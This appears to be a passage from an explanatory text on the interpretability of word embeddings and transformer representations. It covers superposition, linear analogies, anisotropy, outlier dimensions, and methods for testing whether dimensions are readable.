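*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern idea of superposition partly to this work on word senses. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to understand completely, to find out when superposition arises instead of a simpler arrangement.

Each input is a list of $n$ made-up features. A feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list $x$ into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

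$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the last column of the table above. Training minimises the squared errors $(x_i-x'_i)^2$, each multiplied by its feature's importance.

How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are zero. If they are never zero, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the others. If they are zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is a triangle. A network without the ReLU never makes features share dimensions, however rare they are, so it stores only as many features as it has dimensions.

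The case of two equally important features and one dimension shows why rarity matters. Each feature is on with probability $p$. The network can store the first exactly and always guess the average for the second, which gives a mean squared error equal to the second's variance, $p/3-p^2/4$. Or it can point them in opposite directions and store $x_1-x_2$. The ReLU then restores both perfectly unless both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the mean squared error is $p^2/3$. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p=0.1$, its error is about a ninth of the error from dropping a feature. This result depends on the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear reading of two features in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

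Elhage and colleagues found that their networks put features that tend to occur together at right angles where there was room. Where there was not, the networks placed these features side by side or merged them into a single direction representing their sum. The merging resembles what SVD did with "cat", "car" and "jaguar". Properties of words are often correlated in this way (most fruits are edible). But most work on superposition has assumed rare, uncorrelated features, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

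Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They trained their networks on an endless supply of fresh examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, extended the experiments to overfitting, where a network learns its particular training examples too closely. The mathematics has since become more rigorous, with results such as the bounds of Garg and colleagues, but the evidence from large models is still indirect. The usual sign of superposition is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that simply rotating perpendicular features also produces such neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that methods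 like sparse coding can recover readable features even without superposition.

That last point also applies to the atoms of discourse, since a search set to find 2,000 directions will return 2,000. The better evidence is that when Arora and colleagues repeated the search from different random starts, a large share of the atoms came back nearly unchanged. That would be odd if the number were only an artefact of the request.

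### King, man, woman, queen

We have assumed so far that a feature is a direction. The best-known evidence for this comes from analogies like the one with Madrid and Paris. In the most famous one, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen", as if the difference between the sexes were a step in one direction.

Nothing in the training asks for this. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derive it from the fact that word vectors approximately factor a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two words $a$ and $b$ and any neighbour $c$,

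$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,c)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid a,b)}{p(c)}-s_c+t$$

The first term on the right measures how much more likely $c$ becomes when $a$ and $b$ are both nearby. The other two measure how far $a$ and $b$ depend on each other, in the presence of $c$ ($s_c$) and in general ($t$). We can write this equation once for "king" and "woman" and once for "queen" and "man", then subtract one from the other. The first terms cancel if the two pairs predict nearly the same neighbours, and the rest cancel if the words in one pair depend on each other about as much as those in the other. If both conditions hold, "king" + "woman" ≈ "queen" + "man", which is the analogy.

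The derivation applies to the full table, with one number per context word. Allen and Hospedales assume, rather than prove, that word2vec's compression to a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves the sums. They also criticised a rival proof in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), by Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst. That paper has since appeared in a version with explicit assumptions and a revised argument.

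But why should "king" and "woman" predict the same neighbours as "queen" and "man"? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason. In their model a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, written as +1 and −1. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Logarithms turn products into sums, so in the simplest case, for words $i$ and $j$ with attributes $\alpha_i^k$ and $\alpha_j^k$,

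$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\text{constant}+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. Apart from the constant, this is a dot product of two lists of attributes, each entry scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$. The word vectors are therefore the attribute lists themselves, up to a rotation. Changing "male" to "female" changes one entry by the same amount for every word, and analogies hold exactly.

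This also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work after deleting every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". A model with eight attributes has 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in its co-occurrence table, and the deletion affects only 256 of those cells. Every other cell still carries the effect of the attribute. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia counts and lost little accuracy. In a version of the model with twelve attributes, analogies also still worked after random noise and the removal of more than 97% of the table.

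The model needs at most one more dimension than it has attributes, so it explains directions without relying on superposition. It doesn't cover words with several senses, such as "bank", a limitation Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much the analogies prove

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, notes that "king" − "man" + "woman" can be expected to give "queen" only if the search excludes those three words, as the usual test does. The difference between "woman" and "man" may be small, which would leave the sum close to "king". With "king" excluded, "queen" could then be the top result just because it is close to "king".

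Ethayarajh also questioned whether a relation has to be a step at all. He took the average difference vector for each relation and applied it to 2,000 random words. He then looked for the rotation (allowing mirror images) that best imitated the result, and for the best linear map of any kind. He scored each by how often it carried a word to its partner:

| Relation | Adding a vector | Rotation | Any linear map |
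|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 96.6% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Currencies | 26.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Opposites | 51.7% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| Plural nouns | 89.2% | 89.2% | 91.9% |
| Average of 14 relations | 78.2% | 76.1% | 79.8% |

The rotations were built to imitate the steps, so their success is not independent evidence that relations are rotations. But because they succeed, a good analogy score cannot show whether a relation is a step or a rotation. The rows differ more than the columns do. A country and its capital are a fairly constant step apart, while a country and its currency mostly are not, so "meaning lies along directions" is true of some relations but describes others poorly.

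### Lines, planes and circles

Even a feature that fits the linear picture may have two directions. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a feature changes the vector from the direction used to read the feature. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a vector and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap heavily, but reading "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) recovers both values exactly. To avoid interference, each feature's reading direction must be at right angles to what the other features add, but the added directions can lie close together.

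*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that the units are atomic features, which belong to one large dictionary, and that a model builds each text's vector from only a few of them. The paper proves that if such a dictionary exists, no other can describe the same vectors with fewer features per text, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin "sidewalktree" to save a word, but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree in a field. The proof requires texts in which every small combination of features occurs. This is a strong assumption, since few texts are about cricket, mitochondria and opera at once. In tests on two text-embedding models, sparse autoencoders learned dictionaries of different sizes, and about 70% of the features in those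 with roughly 4,000 reappeared at all five larger sizes.

Some features may not be lines. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues titled "Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear". The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which is naturally drawn as a circle with day $j$ at $(\cos 2\pi j/7,\ \sin 2\pi j/7)$. If Monday is day 0, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. Projecting the circle onto any other line in the plane also gives similar values to some days on opposite sides of the circle.

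The unit of meaning would then be the whole plane, together with a position on the circle. The plane's two axes are as arbitrary as those of the full space. Alternatively, each day can be treated as a separate feature with its own direction. Seven features then share two dimensions, which is another case of superposition.

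## What context changes inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and current language models, gives each occurrence of "bank" its own vector, so that vector doesn't have to average over the word's senses. But its individual numbers are harder to interpret, because the vector holds much more than the meaning of a word.

### How the vector grows

The model starts with a lookup. It has a table with one vector per token, and every "bank" begins with the same one. GPT-2 and BERT then add a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. (Many newer models handle position elsewhere.) The result passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, the two steps are

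$$x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{Attention}(x,\text{other tokens}),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

The attention step brings in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both steps add their outputs to the token's vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

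At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities for the next token or, in BERT, for a hidden word. In a next-token model, the vector that began as "bank" therefore has to become a prediction of what follows "bank". In the layers between, the same few hundred or few thousand numbers encode the word, its position, its grammatical surroundings, its neighbours and a developing prediction, and none of these has coordinates of its own.

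### "Bank" in two sentences

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed "bank" through GPT-2 Small. In their short story, Maya stops at the bank to deposit a check and later sits on a grassy bank by a river. They split each vector into components along directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), and labelled the directions by hand. These were the labels of the strongest components:

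| Stage | "Maya stopped at the bank" | "sitting on the grassy bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | bank or mortgage; room or place; group or team; letter B | the same |
| Layer 0 | security or finance; early in document; school; company; government | security or finance; town or village; material; water; school |
| Layer 8 | financial; place or building; early in document; follows "the"; currency | water; follows "on"; financial; place or building; location |
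| Layer 10 | department; investment; dollar sign; early in document; spacious room | crouch or sit; body movement; on something; area or field; spacious room |

The labels are working guesses, and only some of them concern the meaning of "bank". "Early in document" describes position, "follows 'the'" describes syntax, and "crouch or sit" comes from the rest of Maya's sentence. The riverside "bank" still has a financial component at layer 8, and no single direction separates the two senses.

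GPT-2 also has no access to later words. The story ends with "a bank of earth holding the river in place", just after a mention of counters, accounts and vaults. At that last "bank", the strong components still include "financial" and "investment", because "of earth" has not yet appeared.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Microsoft's model Phi-2. The method uses the vector at "bank" in each context to score the vocabulary, then subtracts one set of scores from the other. The top words for the first context include "slopes", "erosion" and "steep", and those for the second include "doors", "branch" and "closed". Both lists contain the adjective from the prompt, so the difference between the vectors reflects the neighbouring words as well as the sense of "bank".

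### The narrow cone

How far apart are the vectors of one word? Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this for BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier contextual model that was not a transformer. If a word occurs in $n$ contexts and has the vectors $x_1$ to $x_n$ in some layer, its self-similarity is the average cosine between them:

$$\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

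A value of 1 means context makes no difference. A high value is weaker evidence that context has little effect if the vectors of unrelated words are also similar, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words.

That average would be 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and people usually picture it as vectors crowded into a narrow cone.

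After the correction, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models, and almost zero in GPT-2's last layer. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" varied more across contexts than those for most words, although these words are not ambiguous. This suggests that the models do not simply switch between a few fixed senses. The vectors for words in the same sentence grew more alike in ELMo's upper layers and less alike in BERT's. In GPT-2 they were no more alike than those for random words.

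Ethayarajh also estimated how much of the variance in a word's vectors a single static vector could explain. The measure is $\sigma_1^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of the word's vectors. After a similar correction, the average was below 5% in every layer of every model.

The 5% may reflect only how a word's occurrences differ, not how much they have in common. For vectors of equal length, this fraction cannot be lower than their average cosine. Yet the uncorrected figure for GPT-2 was only about 30%, in layers where even random words had an average cosine of about 0.6. The numbers make more sense if the calculation first subtracted each word's average vector, as software for principal components usually does. In that case, the low percentages mean that the differences between a word's occurrences go in many directions.

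### A few dimensions behind the cone

A cone sounds like a property of the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked this by splitting the cosine into the contributions of single dimensions. For dimension $i$ and vectors $u$ and $v$, the contribution is

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. RoBERTa and XLNet are two other transformers of BERT's generation, and all four transformers have 768 dimensions. The last column shows how much of the variation in cosines remains predictable after the top dimension is deleted.

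| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variation explained without the top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% |
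| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% |

In XLNet's final layer, dimension 667 has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 values add up to about 460. If two tokens both have typical values, their cosine similarity is at least 0.97, even if their other 767 values are exact opposites.

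A large constant value would raise every cosine without much changing which pairs are most similar, so the last column shows how far the pattern of similarity changes when dimensions are removed. In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. In GPT-2's last layer, removing one dimension has much less effect, but after three are removed, only 23% of the variation in similarity is still predictable.

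This weakens some of the earlier findings. With five dimensions deleted, the average cosine between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers. Occurrences of the same word were again clearly more alike than random tokens, even in GPT-2's upper layers. The dimensions that had obscured this responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, so they are of little use for comparing word meanings.

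### Removing them from the model

Timkey and van Schijndel call these dimensions rogue, and found that zeroing them in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, got a very different result by intervening throughout the network. They looked at layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which BERT applies at the end of every layer:

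$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are numbers learned for each dimension. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for dimensions in which both $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two of these outlier dimensions, 308 and 381.

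Setting their $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. BERT's loss in predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the right word fell from 10% to about 1%. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. For the missing word in "comedy, ___, and horror", the intact RoBERTa predicted "action" and the damaged one predicted "dinner". Zeroing two random dimensions in BERT instead gave a loss of 2.31.

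The two papers are compatible. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling the outliers in the last layer alone did no harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. GPT-2 was more robust. Disabling one dimension raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once raised its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300-fold.

Removing dimension 308 lowered the score of a BERT trained to rate sentence similarity by 23.4 points, and that of one trained to judge grammaticality by 2.2. Removing 381 lowered the scores by 4.4 and 22.2. These differences don't show that 308 represents similarity and 381 represents grammar. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at these outlier positions, and a value that is large for nearly every token does little to tell tokens apart. A copy of BERT-base from another repository had its outliers in different positions.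 When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before training BERT for each task, the scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the network could largely learn to do without them.

Changing a very large coordinate can affect the whole vector, whether or not that coordinate represents any property of the word. If LayerNorm received a vector like XLNet's, with one value of 180, $\sigma$ would be about 6.5 instead of 0.77, and every other coordinate of the output would be about eight times smaller.

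### Outliers in current models

Newer models have outlier dimensions too, though not all of the same kind. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions. Setting the outliers to zero cut the accuracy of next-token predictions from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14b and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect.

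Here the outliers have an identifiable function, which is to favour common words. When all dimensions except its 36 outliers were set to zero, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. In the full model, those 36 dimensions contributed about as much to the scores of such words as the other 5,084 together. They could almost be labelled "expect a common word", but all 36 would share that label, and it describes the next word rather than the current one. Three of the eight models did not fit the pattern. OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, for example, lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers.

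Massive activations, a separate phenomenon, are enormous values that occur only at particular tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds them in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models. Normalisation makes the vectors of these tokens nearly constant, with few large entries. This helps to produce attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention but contribute little information. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the large values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that they help to regulate gradients during training, in which case they too would have a function without representing a meaning.

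The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while in other models it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the model with the next highest level.

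These shared components complicate a recent finding about ambiguous words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of words such as "bear" in two contexts. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine) rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in late layers, while the next-token predictions kept diverging. They conclude that the late vectors still contain the distinction, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly.

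That may be right, but the distances are raw cosines, so large shared coordinates could account for part of the fall in the late layers. Scott and colleagues reply that models of this type are most anisotropic in their middle layers, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2 was most anisotropic at the end. Some of the test sentences are also poorly chosen. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a model that reads from left to right has seen only "The" before it reaches "bank".

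### Why particular axes stand out

The argument that word2vec's axes are arbitrary implies that outliers like these should not exist. Each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so adjusting those matrices can again cancel any invertible change of coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, and a value of 180 in one coordinate would be extremely unlikely.

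So something favours particular axes, which is usually called giving the space a privileged basis. Any function that acts on each coordinate separately can do this. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate the vector by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Functions like this act on the MLP's neurons, so individual neurons are special in a way that ordinary axes are not. Functions like ReLU don't act directly on the residual stream, but LayerNorm does, with a separate scale for each coordinate.

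Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the possible causes on a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of the residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

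They then replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which counts against the idea that the model needs certain axes to limit rounding errors. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, with a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream, so a transformer can work well without special axes there.

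The main suspect left was Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, which updates each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for that weight and $v_i$ a running average of its square. The division evens out the step sizes. On the first step, a gradient along (1, 0.1) produces a move along (1, 1), and in rotated coordinates the same gradient would produce a different move.

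Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, and later experiments support them. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis when trained with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its averages in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced the outliers by raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam adapt less to each weight.

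Adam can therefore explain why large values line up with coordinates without giving those coordinates a meaning.

### Whether to remove the common directions

If a few directions swamp the similarities, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed this for static vectors. They subtract the average vector $\mu$, find the $D$ directions of greatest variation, $u_1$ to $u_D$, and remove those as well:

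$$v'=(v-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(v-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting $D$ to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, so three for a 300-dimensional vector. The argument for removing the shared directions is that they mostly reflect how frequent a word is rather than what it means. They report consistent improvements on word similarity, analogies, sentence similarity and text classification, in several languages.

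For transformers, Timkey and van Schijndel had more success with standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a dimension with huge values counts no more than any other. Standardisation brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Mu and Viswanath's method also generally helped, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Another option is to compare the ranks of the coordinates without changing the vectors, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest of 768. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) examines this choice for current embedding models.

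Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, dispute that removing the top directions generally helps. They found that Mu and Viswanath's method lowered performance in sentence classification and machine translation. They also split static vectors into the 100 directions with the most variance, the middle 100 and the last 100, and used each set to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. For fastText vectors, the first 100 held 74.5% of the variance and reached 50.7% accuracy, while the last 100 held only 9.3% but reached 56.8%. With GloVe, the first 100 did slightly better. This experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to usefulness, but it doesn't show that the top three directions are worth keeping. The lower classification and translation scores are more direct evidence for that.

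Much of the disagreement may come from the tests. Cosine similarity weights each direction by its size, so a large direction that reflects frequency can distort all the comparisons. A trained classifier learns its own weights, so it can ignore such a direction, or use it if frequency helps with the task. Removing the direction prevents the classifier from using it.

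## How the readability of a dimension is tested

The top words of one of Murphy and colleagues' SVD dimensions are "well, long, if, year, watch". A determined reader could connect "long", "year" and "watch" and call it a dimension about time. Researchers comparing two sets of vectors therefore need a test that depends less on how hard the reader tries.

### Spotting the outsider

The usual test is word intrusion. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which are programs that find themes, or topics, in a collection of documents and give every word a probability under each topic. They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and asked which word did not belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when given "car, teacher, platypus, agile,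 blue, Zaire". The topic models that were better at predicting new text often did worse on this test.

Murphy and colleagues applied the test to word vectors. They sorted the vocabulary by its values on one dimension and took the top five words. The intruder came from the lower half of that list, but it also had to be in the top 10% on some other dimension. One set, from a dimension of their sparse vectors, was

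- bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

where "quickly" is the intruder and the other words are about parts of a house.

A person who guesses blindly picks the intruder one time in six. Murphy and colleagues asked three people about each set and took the majority answer, which would be right only 7% of the time if all three guessed blindly. For 300-dimensional SVD vectors, the majority was right for 46% of the dimensions, which is surprisingly high for lists like "well, long, if, year, watch".

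The way the intruder is chosen may explain part of it. Chang and colleagues wanted an intruder that ranks high elsewhere, so that people would not reject it just for being rare. But with 300 dense dimensions, almost every word is in the top tenth of at least one, so this condition excludes few words. A rare intruder could still stand out among five frequent words that are otherwise unrelated.

A nearly coherent dimension can also fail the test. One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, which counted as a mistake because it was one of the topic's top words. Such agreement on a wrong word is common with word vectors. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave three people a five-word version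 of the test for both ends of each word2vec dimension. All three found the intruder in 9% of cases and chose the same wrong word in 12%.

### Doing without people

Human tests are slow and cost money for every dimension, so researchers often test a sample. *SPINE* (2017), for example, used 300 of its 1,000 dimensions. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, had too many sets of vectors to compare even that way, and adapted an automatic measure called the distance ratio. It uses the same top words $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and an intruder $w_0$, but replaces the human guess with distances between the vectors:

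$$DR=\frac{D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{intra}}},\qquad D_{\text{inter}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(w_i,w_0),\qquad D_{\text{intra}}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{dist}(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}$ is one minus the cosine, and Park and colleagues set $k=5$. For a smaller example, if the top three words were "bathroom", "closet" and "attic", with distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 between them, the average distance would be 0.4. If the intruder "quickly" were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 away from them, its average distance would be 0.9 and the ratio would be 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from each other.

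Averaged over all dimensions, skip-gram vectors scored 1.258 and GloVe vectors 1.095. The GloVe score is close to the ratio of about 1.07 that would result from giving each of the 306,491 words in this vocabulary 300 random numbers. Random vectors would score above 1 because words chosen for their high values on one dimension share a large coordinate, which makes them slightly more similar whatever the dimension means.

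A bigger problem is that the measure relies on the same vectors it is meant to test. If training wrongly puts two unrelated words close together, the ratio counts them as a coherent pair. The measure also scored one kind of sparse vector below the skip-gram vectors it was made from, whereas people in Murphy and colleagues' test did much better with sparse vectors than with dense ones.

Musil and Mareček put the original question to language models instead of people. Because GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, they asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and required at least three correct answers. A model that always picked the third word would get only one right and fail. GPT-3.5 passed for 28% of the ends of word2vec dimensions and GPT-4 for 27%, close to the human rate of 31%. They estimated the practical maximum at about 50%,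 because a dimension usually has a clear meaning at no more than one end.

### Matching dimensions to categories

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues wanted an automatic score that still relied on human judgment. For *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), they compiled SEMCAT, which contains 6,559 words in 110 categories, such as cooking, geography and metals, with an average of 91 words per category. They based it on word lists made for teaching.

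They first asked how strongly each GloVe dimension encodes each category. A high average is not enough. Words for jobs average 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there, so this dimension says almost nothing about jobs. On dimension 57 they average 0.44 against −0.05 for the vocabulary, which is a real difference. The spread also matters, so they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the category's words ($p$) with those of all other words ($q$):

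$$W=\frac14\ln\left[\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right]+\frac14\,\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

On dimension 133, words about cars have almost the same mean as the whole vocabulary (−0.08 against −0.04) but less than half the spread (0.15 against 0.35). The distance between the two distributions is about 0.16, nearly all of it due to the difference in spread. An intrusion test would miss this pattern because car words cluster near the middle of the dimension, and the test checks only whether the highest-ranked words belong together.

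Some dimensions matched one category well, such as dimension 2, which mostly encoded the sciences. But dimension 45 combined housing, rooms and sciences, and dimension 6 had weak links to many categories.

The readability score itself is simpler and uses only the ends of each dimension. For a category $S_j$ with $n_j$ words, take the $\lambda n_j$ highest words on dimension $i$, which form the set $V_i$, and count how much of the category is among them:

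$$IS_{i,j}=100\times\frac{|S_j\cap V_i|}{n_j}$$

Şenel and colleagues recommend $\lambda=5$. For a category of 91 words, they therefore count how many appear among the 455 words with the highest values on a dimension. They repeat this for the 455 words with the lowest values and keep the better result. A dimension's score is that of its best category, and the score for the whole space is the average over dimensions.

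GloVe scored 12.0 and random vectors 5.1. Şenel and colleagues also built two spaces from the SEMCAT categories, with one dimension per category, which scored 51.5 and 71.3. These scores are a useful upper reference but not a fair comparison, because they used the same categories to build the spaces and to grade them. The random score shows how much picking the best match raises a score. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the top 455 words would contain only 0.9% of a given category by chance, but each dimension is scored on the best of 220 attempts (110 categories at two ends).

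A fixed list of categories also misses some readable dimensions. One direction that Musil and Mareček found with independent component analysis grouped the surnames of famous people called David. This group is easy to understand, but a general list of categories is unlikely to include it. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) uses a modified score that allows for smaller groups within the SEMCAT categories, along with a human intrusion test.

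### Labels from language models

None of these tests except the last produces a name for the dimension. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write one. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron is strongly active and writes a short explanation.
2. A model that sees only this explanation predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of other passages.
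3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, but found that they were still worse than explanations written by people.

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers every case in which the feature responds, but also many in which it doesn't. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is right whenever it applies but misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI warns that the correlation score rates broad labels too highly.

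Many researchers now use a cheaper test, in which a language model uses a dimension's label to predict which passages activate that dimension. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini did this with 20 new passages for each of 100 neurons. For a small ordinary transformer, its predictions were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

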